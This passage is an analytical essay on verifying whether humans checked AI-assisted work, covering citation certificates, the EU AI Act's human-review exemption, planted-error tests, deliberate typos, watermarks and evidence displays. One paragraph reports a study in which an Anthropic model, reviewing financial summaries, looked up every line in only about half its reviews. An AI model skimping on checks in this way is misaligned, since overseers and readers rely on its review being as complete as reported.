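An article in the National Law Review objects that such certificates add nothing practical to Rule 11, because a lawyer who recklessly files unverified citations is already breaking that rule. The certificates are also weak evidence that anyone checked the citations. Suppose a court requires a certificate with every filing and receives 1,000 filings, 400 of them with unchecked citations. If nearly all the filers sign, a judge who sees a certificate should still think there is about a 40% chance that the citations are unchecked. LoDuca would probably have signed one too, because he trusted a colleague of many years.

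A certificate can still persuade some people to check. If 100 of the 400 careless filers look up their cases because the form reminds them to, the unchecked share falls to 30%. That would be a benefit, even though the judge couldn't tell which filings had improved. There is little sign of this so far, since known cases rose steeply in 2025, when many courts already had such rules. The Denver court's wording also has the advantage of naming authorities and quotations. A lawyer who has certified that a human verified every quotation can't easily argue about what counts as a reasonable inquiry.

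Courts could instead ask for something they can inspect. The same article proposes that lawyers file a copy of every case they cite. Rule 32.1(b) of the federal appeals courts' procedural rules already requires this for federal decisions that are not in a publicly accessible database. A second article in the National Law Review argues for links to a legal database or an official website. Someone who tries to link to an invented case will find no page for it and so discover the mistake before the judge does. In March 2026, eDiscovery Today's *Will Requiring Mandatory Hyperlinks* relayed a report that Illinois would be the first court system to formalise a requirement for such links.

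Lawyers disagree about whether mandatory hyperlinks would help. In Law360's *Attys Split Over Mandatory Hyperlinks To Curb Fake AI Cases*, law school dean Stefanie Lindquist says they would make citations quicker to verify, while legal ethics specialist Tyler Maulsby doubts they would reduce fake cases and worries about overworked lawyers. A model can also invent a link or attach a real one to the wrong source, as happened with about a third of the fake references at NeurIPS.

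*Mata* is a good test of this objection, because the court asked for copies and received invented ones. The copies still helped, because each one gave details that the judge could check with the court that had supposedly issued it. After that, the lawyers could no longer pass the problem off as a formatting error. Links to an official database are safer than copies because the filer can't write the page the judge reads.

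Links work less well when the filing misstates a real case, because an opponent can open the right page in seconds but someone still has to read it. UNC Law Library cites a study by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found that legal research tools that search a database before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Those figures include answers that cited a real source for something it did not support.

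Links also don't prove that a human checked anything, since software can add them. A link gives the judge good evidence that the case exists, but not that the lawyer read it. The reproducers in reports to curl have the same limitation.

### Human review under the EU AI Act

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, gives publishers a legal reason to say that a human reviewed their text. Except in law enforcement, organisations that publish text to inform the public on a matter of public interest must disclose if they used AI to generate or alter it. They are exempt if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

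In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission (2026) interprets "public interest" broadly. Its examples include a listed company's report to investors and an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision. The duty doesn't cover novels, internal company documents or a consultant's advice to a client, so most workslop falls outside it.

The Commission defines human review as "the deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by someone with relevant knowledge. The reviewer must at least check the facts. Spell-checking, automated review, a quick approval and merely having an editorial policy don't count. If a publisher uses AI to make substantive changes after an editor has signed off, it loses the exemption. In Europe, Dawn would probably have had to label its report on car sales or have a person review it again after the AI edit, even if a journalist had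 already checked the figures.

Since the law requires a label only for AI text that nobody has properly reviewed, a label could serve as a warning that no one checked the text. But publishers may also label reviewed text voluntarily, and readers can't tell the difference. Unlabeled text may have been written by a person, written by a model and reviewed by an editor, or published in violation of the law.

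*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out what publishers must document. The code is voluntary, but Reed Smith reports that the Commission has formally assessed it as adequate, so following it is the simplest way to demonstrate compliance. Media companies already subject to editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories must record the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and describe the procedures and staff they use to ensure review before publication. They do not have to document individual reviews.

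Most of these records would look the same if the reviewers approved work without checking it. Suppose two websites each employ two reviewers and publish 20 AI-written articles a day. The reviewers at one site compare every article with its sources, while those at the other only click "approve". Both sites can truthfully name an editor, describe a procedure and list two members of staff.

The staffing information could expose a more extreme case. If the second site published 500 articles a day, two people working eight hours would have less than two minutes for each. A regulator could calculate this from the site's records and a count of its published articles, much as Stephan's 400 documents a day showed how little time he had for each. But the code calls only for an overview of staffing, and a publisher may leave out its reviewers' hours.

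The guidelines and the code are therefore in some tension. The Commission says an editorial policy is not enough, but also says authorities will focus on whether signatories have carried out the code's measures, which mainly consist of having a policy and a responsible person. Authorities can still investigate complaints, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower).

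Demanding a file on every article could reveal journalists' sources and would give officials a reason to search a newsroom's notes. The files could also become another formality. GMAC's notaries kept a log of what they notarised but still certified oaths that nobody had sworn. A regulator could learn more by choosing ten published articles at random and asking the editor where the facts came from.

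### What a signature makes possible

These signatures were at first poor evidence that anyone had checked the work, but they became useful once something went wrong. Cox could question Stephan because Stephan's name was on the affidavit. If GMAC had been allowed to file an unsigned computer printout, homeowners' lawyers would have had no witness to question and no false oath to expose.

A signature also establishes in advance who must check the work. Because LoDuca had signed, he could not escape responsibility by blaming Schwartz or ChatGPT. arXiv's ban relies on the same principle.

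Punishment can make a false signature more expensive than an honest one, as a costly signal requires. Suppose a lawyer needs two hours to check the citations in a brief and could bill $300 an hour for other work. Skipping the check saves $600. If courts catch 2% of those who skip it and fine them $5,000, the expected fine is only $100. To outweigh the saving, the fine would have to exceed $30,000, or the courts would have to catch more than 12%.

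An invented case is probably much more likely to be detected in a contested lawsuit, because the other side has every reason to look it up. The airline's lawyers in *Mata* raised the problem within about two weeks. Suspension also harms a lawyer far more than a fine does. In uncontested foreclosures, hardly anyone checked, and the threat of a perjury charge did little to discourage false declarations. Readers of a news website are in a similar position to the judges in those foreclosures, since no opponent checks the text for them.

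Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. According to Cox, paying Stephan a low wage to sign papers cost GMAC less than training enough people who knew the loans. Punishing only the signer would leave the employer free to hire another. A modest improvement would be to require each signed statement to include the number of documents the signer signed that day. A judge reading one of Stephan's affidavits would then have seen that he had signed about 400.

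## Planted errors as a test of whether reviewers are looking

A manager who doubts that a reviewer is checking reports can put a known mistake in one and see whether the reviewer finds it. The manager might change a growth rate from 4.2% to 2.4%, record the change, send the report for review, and restore the right figure before anyone uses the report. The mistake has to be a hidden error, since a spell-checker could find a typo. An objection to the false rate is better evidence of checking than a signature or a long review time, because someone who never compares the rate with its source will hardly ever question it. Atlassian's researchers used the same idea when they built two flaws into their help-desk proposal.

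One missed error is weak evidence that nobody checked a report, because careful reviewers miss things too. Suppose an attentive reviewer finds each planted error with probability 0.7. That reviewer will miss a single planted error 30% of the time, but will miss all three of three planted errors only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If each of the 600 checked and 400 unchecked reports from earlier contains three planted errors, all three will remain in the 400 unchecked reports and in about 16 of the checked ones. A report that comes back with all three in place is therefore 96% likely to be unchecked. With only one planted error in each report, the figure would be 69%.

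A planted error can also confirm that checking took place, which clean prose cannot. If the reviewer replies that a planted growth rate should be 4.2%, someone or something has almost certainly looked up the figure.

### Estimating the errors that remain

The same test can estimate how many real errors a reviewer missed. Suppose the reviewer finds 7 of 10 planted errors and also reports 14 real ones. If the reviewer finds real errors at the same rate of 70%, then 14 is 70% of the total, so the report had 14 ÷ 0.7 = 20 real errors and 6 are left.

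This method comes from software testing, where it is called error seeding or "bebugging". Around 1970 the programmer Gerald Weinberg suggested secretly adding bugs to a program to make its programmer less overconfident. He borrowed the idea from radar stations, where a system showed operators false aircraft to keep them alert during long, uneventful shifts. Harlan Mills of IBM then used seeded bugs to estimate how many real ones remained.

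The estimate assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to find. If the reviewer finds 70% of the planted errors but only 35% of the real ones, the report had 40 real errors and 26 are left. If the real errors are easier to find and the reviewer catches 93% of them, there were 15 and only one is left. Weinberg conceded that nobody can imitate a real bug as well as a radar system can imitate an aircraft.

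Ten planted errors are also too few for a precise estimate. A reviewer who finds 7 of 10 could plausibly have a long-run detection rate from 35% to 93%, so the report could have had between 15 and 40 real errors even if the assumption holds. Finding 70 of 100 would narrow the range to between 18 and 23 real errors, but no one could hide 100 mistakes in an ordinary report.

### False bombs in real luggage

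Airport security screeners check X-ray images of bags for bombs, guns and knives. They hardly ever see one, and people who search for something rare are more likely to miss it when it appears. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, a system that plants a recorded X-ray image of a weapon in the image of a passenger's bag. After the screener responds, the software reveals that the weapon was a test.

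According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), the system is meant to make threats less rare, give screeners regular feedback, and show their employer what share of the false threats each screener finds. At many airports, under an EU regulation, screeners whose share falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

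Screeners at the European airport in the study found 88% of the false threats, and earlier studies had reported rates of about 80% to 90%. When 51 professional screeners rated how realistic 600 of the images looked, they judged 34% unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it was somewhere no terrorist would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners judged 65% of the images of loose items in trays unrealistic, compared with 8% of the images of bags.

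Unrealistic images are probably easier to spot, so the 88% likely overstates how well screeners would detect real weapons. These images can't have raised the score much, though, because even if screeners had found all of them, they would still have found 82% of the realistic ones. The greater uncertainty is whether a realistic false bomb is as hard to find as a real one, which screeners can't judge because they have hardly ever seen a real bomb. The scores are more reliable for comparing screeners with each other, since those who find more false threats also do better on a separate certification test.

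Riz à Porta and colleagues did not compare screeners who worked with and without the system. They argue that it keeps people attentive based on other research about rare targets and feedback. That research is also relevant to offices, where a reader who finds one error in every 500 AI-written documents gets about as little feedback as a screener waiting for a bomb. Planting an error in every twentieth document would give the reader more feedback.

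### What peer reviewers found

Medical journals have run this test on expert reviewers. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that the British Medical Journal had already accepted, added eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two weaknesses each. None found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process* (2024).

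The experiment also tested whether signing their reports made reviewers check more carefully. Godlee and her colleagues randomly assigned some reviewers to sign their reports and others to stay anonymous, and removed the authors' names from some copies of the paper. Reviewers in each group found an average of between 1.7 and 2.1 weaknesses, and the differences between groups were not significant.

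A larger trial at the same journal gave similar results. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some reviewers received training between papers, either in person or from a self-taught package, but it made little difference. A later review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, likewise concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

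A reviewer who reported few of the planted errors could still have been looking. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, received the paper with eight errors without knowing that it was part of an experiment. In a letter to Times Higher Education, she recalled that she told the journal the paper had a number of fatal flaws, listed three, and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted. They never asked her to. She had read the paper well enough to reject it, but her score in the experiment would have been at most three out of eight.

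Her case is a good reason not to read too much into individual scores, but stopping early can't explain most of the missed errors in Schroter's trial. Reviewers who did not reject the papers had no such reason to stop, yet they found fewer errors than those who rejected them. The flaw reviewers reported most often was biased randomisation, a way of assigning patients to treatments that could have favoured one group. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

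Low scores can also be bad luck. If every reviewer reads carefully but has only a 25% chance of noticing each of eight errors, one in ten will find none and get the same score as someone who never opened the paper. But luck doesn't explain all the variation between reviewers. *Keep calm and carry on* gives the standard deviation of scores on Schroter's first paper as 1.9 errors, while chance alone would produce about 1.4 if all the reviewers were equally good. A planted-error test can therefore measure something about a reviewer, but it takes more than one paper.

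### One hundred errors in ten psychology papers

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) applied the method to AI reviewers. He planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several general-purpose models and two commercial review tools. His first set of errors was so easy that the models found nearly all of them. For the final set, he also deleted information readers would need, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure.

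OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, finding 71 of the 100 errors, and the commercial tool Reviewer3 did worst, finding 30. Together, the systems found 93. Litvak ran them between March and June, and newer models would probably do better. He also reports that another team planted errors in papers from eight fields, and its best method found 71.6% of them.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak created one of them by removing a paper's statements about pre-registration (a public record of the study plan made in advance) and about whether the authors had reported all their measures. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the authors ran many analyses and published only the ones that worked.

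These seven errors show how the estimate of remaining errors can fail. If the eleven entries in Litvak's ranking had missed errors independently, practically none of the 100 would have gone undetected. Seven did, because some errors are hard for every system to find. Someone who planted only wrong numbers could conclude that a panel of models misses almost nothing, even if the papers were full of omissions.

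Litvak did not measure false positives, which are objections to things that aren't wrong. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 each, and found about seven planted errors per paper. The other comments may identify real faults in the original papers or be false positives. False positives matter because a reviewer who objected to every sentence would find every planted wrong statement. Litvak's 71 also can't be compared with the two or three errors the BMJ's reviewers found, because they read different papers with different flaws.

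Another weakness is that Litvak, who created the errors with help from Anthropic's Claude, did not check all 100 by hand. *Tampered ML* (2026) has a good procedure for checking planted errors. Reviewers see an original experiment design beside an altered one, without knowing which is which, and choose the sounder. They then learn what the planted flaw was and judge whether it was fair and consequential. A manager could check planted errors the same way before testing anyone with them.

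### People reviewing AI output

Researchers have recently begun planting errors in AI output that people must review. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues. Twenty primary care doctors received 18 messages from fictional patients, each with an AI-drafted reply, and four of the drafts contained errors. According to the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, and 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts went out unedited. Some doctors must therefore have edited a draft and still left the error in, so edits are weak evidence that a reviewer checked the text. Three quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reports that all but one of the 20 doctors sent at least one reply that contained an error.

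In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced code with a silent defect. Those who missed it were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect and misread it. These people were looking, so a reviewer who misses a planted error may also need better methods rather than more diligence.

The most informative of these experiments also measured false alarms. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 experts with teaching experience score 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, from 1 to 5. The experts then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, and rated how much they agreed. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They had told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores. They discarded eight of these planted errors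 as unfair, which left 26.

The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and with 10% of the scores that were about right, so they were reading and not objecting at random. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. A test with only large errors would have made the same people look much more careful.

Dong and colleagues note that experts who spotted an error rarely changed their score. This may be reasonable, since an expert who thinks the AI is wrong has a good reason to keep the original score. Of 312 scores experts gave where an error was planted, only about 11 moved towards the wrong value.

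All these results suggest that the 0.7 in the first example is too optimistic for most kinds of review. The harder the planted errors are to find, the more of them a manager needs before concluding that someone isn't looking:

| Chance of finding each planted error | Taken from | Chance of missing three in a row | Planted errors needed to bring the chance of missing all of them below 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
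| 88% | airport screeners | 0.2% | 2 |
| 70% | the first example | 2.7% | 3 |
| 44% | Dong and colleagues | 18% | 7 |
| 33% | Schroter and colleagues, third paper | 30% | 9 |
| 25% | Godlee and colleagues | 42% | 13 |

The measured rates are averages that may include people who weren't paying attention, so a careful reviewer would probably do better. A manager can check this by first trying the planted errors on a few colleagues who have agreed to check thoroughly. The manager can keep thirteen errors from being conspicuous by planting one in each of thirteen reports rather than all of them in one.

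The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, suggests in *Human review* that organisations could run "mystery shopping exercises" with deliberately misleading information to ensure that human review of AI decisions is meaningful. These exercises are only an option in its audit guidance, and no organisation appears to have published results from running them routinely.

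### Planting errors in real work

People can mistake a planted error for a real one. In April 2006 a screener at Atlanta's airport saw what looked like a bomb on her X-ray screen. The image was a test, and *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation* (Schneier, 2006) explains that the software should have shown the words "This is a test" after a short delay but failed to. Staff searched the bags for the device, and officials closed the security checkpoints for two hours. No planes left for more than an hour, and arrivals were at least 90 minutes late, according to AviationPros.

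In Atlanta the staff at least noticed the false bomb, but a false figure that nobody notices could be published. If a company plants three errors in each of 1,000 reports and fails to remove 1% of them, it will send out 30 planted errors. Keeping an untouched copy of each report helps, but someone must then transfer the reviewer's corrections to it, and a reviewer who trusted the false figure may have changed other figures to match.

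Some planted errors are too dangerous for live work. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the researchers made a suggestion wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. A hospital that tested its doctors this way on real patients would have to reveal each false suggestion before anyone acted on the reading.

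Medical schools could avoid this risk by using invented patients. *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) proposes that trainees correct AI-written notes of simulated consultations, with planted errors that become gradually harder. Trainees would also estimate how many errors they had caught, then see the true number. The notes should include omissions, which Raka and colleagues identify as the most common error in AI-written notes and which were hardest for Litvak's systems. The proposal is untested, and no study has measured whether trainees catch such errors. A simulation would also show only whether trainees can find errors when they know they are practising, not whether they still look for them in routine work.

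Reviewers who know about planted errors may hunt for them instead of checking the work. A screener can learn to look for weapons at odd angles, and an office reviewer can look for figures that don't fit the surrounding text. Suppose a report has 20 real errors, and such a reviewer finds 9 of 10 planted errors but only 5 real ones. The formula then gives an estimate of 5.6 real errors in total, which implies that fewer than one is left when there are actually 15. Errors copied from past reports would be harder to recognise as planted than invented ones, and probably closer to the real errors in how hard they are to find.

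Secret tests may also damage trust between colleagues, particularly if managers use them to punish people. Telling reviewers in advance that some reports contain planted errors seems fairer, and it may not spoil the test. In Godlee's experiment, one group didn't know it was in a study, and the researchers detected no difference in how many weaknesses its members found compared with the other reviewers. But knowing about a study is different from knowing about planted errors. Reviewers who expect planted errors may work harder, which a manager would presumably welcome as long as they don't limit the effort to the reports most likely to contain one.

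The hardest problem is that a reviewer can pass the test by using a model. GPT-5.5 reviewed each of Litvak's papers for about 30 cents and found 71% of the planted errors, so a reviewer who pasted a paper into it without reading it could do as well as the attentive person in the first example. Passing would then show that the paper had been checked, but not that a human had checked it. That may be enough for a manager who mainly wants correct reports, but not if the reviewer is supposed to supply knowledge that the model lacks, such as whether anyone will visit a new help-desk site.

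Handing the work to a model does not guarantee a full check either. In an experiment from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), one of Anthropic's models reviewed short financial summaries, some of which contained one planted wrong figure. The researchers counted how many lines of the companies' accounts the model looked up. At an error rate of 5%, checking everything would take nearly as long as checking nothing and dealing with the errors later. The model looked up every line in only 54% of its reviews at that rate.

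## Authorship marks and displays of evidence

Readers who can't tell whether anyone checked a text often ask instead whether a person wrote it, which made typos respectable in 2026. The Atlantic's *The Typo Vibe Shift* describes job applicants who put typos in their cover letters on purpose, to prove they wrote the letters themselves. Nicole Ellison, a professor at the University of Michigan, found in 2006 that spelling mistakes in dating profiles put people off. In *Does a typo prove you're human?*, Hindi (2026) reports that she now thinks a typo "maybe signals that you actually do care", because the writer took the time to write the message personally.

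BCG's *UK Employers Seek Typos to Spot AI-Written Applications* describes a survey of 250 British business leaders in which 69% preferred applications with minor mistakes because these reassured them that the applicant hadn't used AI. These employers penalise candidates who proofread. In *Writers are now deliberately making mistakes*, Pal (2026) reports that some people who write every word themselves add mistakes because they fear a false accusation, since even polished human prose can now pass for a chatbot's.

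A typo takes one keystroke, so anyone can fake this sign of human authorship. Chatbot users can add typos by hand or pay for software that does it. Ben Horwitz, a Harvard business student, built a browser extension called Sinceerly that shortens AI-written emails and makes them less polished, at levels called "subtle", "human" and "CEO". Fast Company's *This 'anti-Grammarly' AI tool adds typos to your emails on purpose* gives the price as $4.99 a month. Horwitz meant it as satire, but he also sent emails written with it to five chief executives and got four replies. He sent no ordinary emails for comparison, so the typos may not have caused the replies.

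Even a genuine typo would only be a sign of authorship. An applicant can add one to a letter after checking every date in it or without reading it at all. Suppose 10% of writers add a deliberate typo, whether or not they have checked their work. In the earlier example of 1,000 reports, 60 of the 600 checked reports and 40 of the 400 unchecked ones would then contain one. A report with a deliberate typo would therefore have a 40% chance of being unchecked, the same as any other report in the example.

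The fashion for deliberate typos also makes errors a weaker sign that nobody checked a report. After language models had made accidental errors rare, a manager who found one could still be 87% sure that nobody had checked the report. Once reports also contain deliberate typos that the manager can't tell from accidental ones, that falls to about 44%.

### Labels, watermarks and writing histories

A "Made with AI" label explicitly discloses the use of AI, and the EU now offers free icons for this. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the "AI generated" icon is for work with no human contribution beyond the prompt, and the "AI modified" icon is for human work that a model has partly changed. Neither icon shows whether anyone checked the result.

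Watermarks are harder to leave out because the company that runs the model adds them. In a simple version, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into two halves at each word, and the model slightly favours one half. About 50% of the words in ordinary text come from the favoured half. If the model takes 60% of its words from that half, a 200-word passage contains about 120 favoured words, which ordinary text would reach only about three times in 1,000. A 50-word passage contains about 30, which ordinary text reaches one time in ten, so a detector needs a fairly long passage. The EU's voluntary code calls for companies to watermark text of more than 200 tokens and exempts shorter text because no current method works on it. Companies may also restrict the detector for plain text to experts such as researchers and fact-checkers, since it is less reliable than the detectors for images or sound,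 so an ordinary manager may not be able to use it.

The duty to mark AI output took effect in August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the Commission's page on the code by Bontcheva and colleagues. It is too early to know how well the marks survive in practice.

Even a perfect watermark would not show whether anyone had checked the text. Human review can free a publisher from having to label an article, but the model company must still watermark it, so an article that an editor checked line by line can carry the same mark as one pasted straight from a chatbot. The mark can't identify the editor either. According to PPC Land, under the Commission's guidelines the mark concerns how the content came about, and companies shouldn't process information about the creator for this purpose. The watermark weakens if an editor replaces many of the words, but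 also if another program paraphrases the text.

A recorded writing history contains more information. Some word processors keep every version of a document, and some tools also log each keystroke and pasted passage, so a teacher or client can see how the text was written. Someone can defeat this by retyping a chatbot's answer or having a program type it with pauses and corrections. The history also records typing, while most checking happens elsewhere, so an analyst who checks forty figures and finds them all correct leaves no edits.

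A document's edit history can, however, be good evidence that nobody checked the work. If a 3,000-word report was pasted in all at once at 4:56 and its author sent it at 4:58, nobody checked it in that document, though someone may have checked the text before pasting it. This evidence is one-sided, like a doctor's 1.2 seconds on an insurance claim.

### How well people recognise model text

There is little evidence that readers can recognize AI text without a mark, though many believe they can. In BCG's survey, 66% of business leaders said it was easy to tell when an applicant had used AI. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 that tested such claims on text, images and voices. In 17 of them, the researchers concluded that people had not shown they could do better than chance. Of the 24 estimates for text, only two were clearly above 50%. In one,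 576 readers of Hungarian stories were right 66% of the time. In the other, people told beforehand that their chat partner might be an AI were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for people in the same study who weren't told.

"Two of 24" somewhat understates readers' accuracy, because Ramos calculated the uncertainty of each estimate from the number of people judging and ignored how many texts each had judged. Two experienced raters of applications to a physical therapy course recognised AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but with only two raters, the margin of error around even a perfect score would extend down to 34%, so their result doesn't count as clearly above chance. The review also covers only one database, and Ramos screened the first 1,200 of 22,541 search results. Average accuracy was still poor in the studies most relevant here, which tested application statements,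 manuscripts and academic essays. People were right 58% of the time in those studies, and they often thought the AI-written documents were better.

Some people are much better than average at telling whether a person or a model wrote an article. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid people $2 an article to make this judgement. Five experts, who all frequently used models for editing or copywriting, judged 300 articles, half of them written by models, and their majority vote was wrong about one. Four people who seldom or never used chatbots for writing identified 57% of the AI articles but also labelled about half of the human ones as AI, and they were nearly as confident as the experts.

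The result is impressive, but it comes from a selected group. After one frequent user did very well on an early batch, Russell and colleagues recruited four more people with similar backgrounds. A panel of five also costs $10 an article. Individual experts were less reliable than the vote. One of them relied heavily on signs of informality, much as someone who trusts typos does, and recognised only five of 30 articles by OpenAI's o1-pro and none of the 30 that o1-pro wrote with instructions to sound human.

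The experts' most common clues were words that models overused, such as "crucial" and "testament", but the models they faced dated from 2024, and clues like these don't last. Novaknown's *How to Tell AI Writing From Human Writing* (2026) reports that "delve", once a notorious favourite, had almost vanished from chatbot prose in 2025. 程 (2026), in *为了去AI味，人类开始主动写烂文章了*, reports that GPT-6 Astra uses the long dash an eighth as often as people do, so a reader who still treats it as a giveaway will mostly accuse humans. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), ten readers relied on popular beliefs of this kind when guessing which of two translations came from a machine, and five guessed right.

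Writers can also adjust their writing when they expect suspicion. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) compared texts by people who had seen a warning about AI detection with texts by people who hadn't. In 1,999 comparisons, judges picked the warned writer's text as the human one 54% of the time, a small effect from a single warning.

Frequent users may still be able to recognize text written by newer models, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment. That ability would hardly help a manager who wants to know whether anyone checked the work. By October, every recent security report to curl involved AI to some extent, so even a perfect judge of authorship would have given the same verdict on all of them.

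### Showing readers what supports each claim

Some designers have therefore stopped trying to mark authorship and tried to show readers the evidence instead. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a sidebar that shows how many of a text's claims have support and where that support comes from. They asked 81 people without expert knowledge to read short academic summaries about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing. Some summaries were true, and others were fluent inventions, such as a history of silk under a "Hua Dynasty" that never existed. Each participant read one summary on each topic and rated how factual it was from 0 to 10. One of the three summaries had no signal, one had a "Made with AI" banner and one had the sidebar.

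| What readers saw | Average rating, fabricated | Average rating, true | Gap | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 | −0.21 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | 1.66 | 0.68 |
| Evidence sidebar | 3.93 | 8.08 | 4.15 | 1.82 |

Without a signal, readers showed no detectable ability to tell true summaries from fabricated ones. With the sidebar, they rated true summaries 1.82 standard deviations higher. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of a true summary would be higher than a random rating of a fabricated one about 90% of the time.

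The researchers, who knew which summaries were true, set the sidebar by hand rather than generating it with a program. A true summary appeared beside "5/5" claims and a list of sources, and a fabricated one beside an empty display. The experiment therefore measured whether participants would believe a display that was always correct, and they mostly did. This is a fair test of the design, and Zhang and colleagues describe the result as an upper limit, but it does not show how readers respond to an incorrect display. Readers who trust a correct "5/5" this much would presumably trust an incorrect one just as much, and would then believe in the Hua Dynasty more firmly than readers with no display.

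The comparison with no signal is weaker than it looks because the true summaries in that condition were all about quantum computing, while the fabricated ones were about silk or matcha. If people find quantum computing less believable than silk or matcha, this could hide some ability to spot fabrications. Zhang and colleagues also blame fluent writing for misleading readers, but all the summaries were fluent, so the experiment can't show whether clumsier ones would have fooled fewer people. A reader who knows nothing about the history of silk can't tell that an emperor is invented, however badly the sentence is written.

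The banner's effect is similarly hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues argue that AI labels make people discount accurate text, but in their experiment true summaries got higher ratings with the label than without it (6.70 against 5.78), probably because the topics differed. They cite better evidence from Altay and Gilardi, whose experiments found that an AI label lowered the perceived accuracy of news headlines even when the headline was true or a person had written it. A health study they also cite found no significant effect. One participant in Zhang's experiment said the banner "seemed like a warning vs being informative", which is a reasonable description because the label gives no information about the claims.

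### How the automatic score works, and why it fails

Zhang and colleagues did build a program that calculates a score for such a display. It works as follows:

1. A language model splits the text into separate factual claims.
2. The program searches the web for each claim and takes the top three results.
3. Each result earns points for the website's reputation, which is 1 for governments, universities, Wikipedia and major news outlets, 0.1 for sites such as Reddit, and 0.5 for most others. The program multiplies this by the cube of the share of the claim's capitalised words that appear in the search result. A reputable page with half of the words therefore earns only 0.125.
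4. The program adds up the points for each claim, raises each sum to the power 1.2 so that several sources for one claim count extra, adds the claims together, and squeezes the total into a range from 0 to 1.
5. It has the model answer the original question five times and counts how many of the ten possible pairs of answers agree, or at least don't contradict each other. It multiplies the score by that share. If one answer contradicts the other four, four of the ten pairs conflict and the score falls by 40%.

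They tested it on 200 answers from GPT-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model. A larger model judged 41 of the answers wrong. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one has the higher score 53.5% of the time (an AUC of 0.535), compared with 50% by chance. With only 41 wrong answers, the true figure could be anywhere from 43% to 64%. The display in the experiment was always right, so the results show what a correct display could do for readers, but the audit shows that this program can't supply one.

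The evidence part of the score did worse than the whole score, at 47%. Checking whether the five answers agreed did better, at 60%. On 50 questions about recent events, this check reached 92%, but the model that judged those answers had no reference answers and counted only three as wrong. Checking for agreement also can't catch a mistake that a model makes every time, which was the most common kind among the best models in Kelly and colleagues' test.

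Much of the failure comes from the formula, which gives a page points for containing the right names whether or not the page supports the claim. For the claim "Canberra is larger than Sydney", a government page stating that Sydney is larger than Canberra contains both names and gets full points. Most of the test questions were about popular misconceptions, and many pages mention the right names for those.

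The score is also a total, although Zhang and colleagues call it a density. Two claims that each have three reputable, fully matching pages are enough for a score of 0.90, well above the 0.7 they treat as high trust. Adding ten claims with no support doesn't lower the score, unless they make the five answers contradict one another. Longer answers contain more claims and so tend to score higher. This may partly explain why answers about settled knowledge, which averaged 98 words, scored 0.79, while answers about recent events, which averaged 54 words, scored 0.64. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to how well established the knowledge is.

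A better program could fix some of this. A current model could read each page and decide whether it supports the claim, and the 17 to 26 seconds that the program took per answer would be no obstacle for a report. But a new finding would still look made up because few pages support it, and someone who wanted a high score could still publish pages that repeat a false claim. The display could become good evidence that the claims are right, but it wouldn't show that a human had checked them, because it would look the same either way.

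### A record of what someone checked

To show that a person checked the work, a display has to include the person. Auditors have long kept working papers that record what they examined, who did it and what they found. A writer could attach a short version to any report, with a line for each claim. In this invented example, a company is reviewing its year:

| Claim in the final report | Checked against | Checked by | What changed |
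|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue grew 4.2% | Annual accounts, page 31: £48.1 million, then £50.1 million | Priya, 3 March | Draft had 2.4% |
| Two thirds of customers renewed | Customer database, saved search "renewals": 1,312 of 1,968 | Tom, 3 March | Nothing |
| Two of three competitors charge more | Saved copies of the three price lists, 2 March | Priya, 4 March | Draft had "all competitors" |

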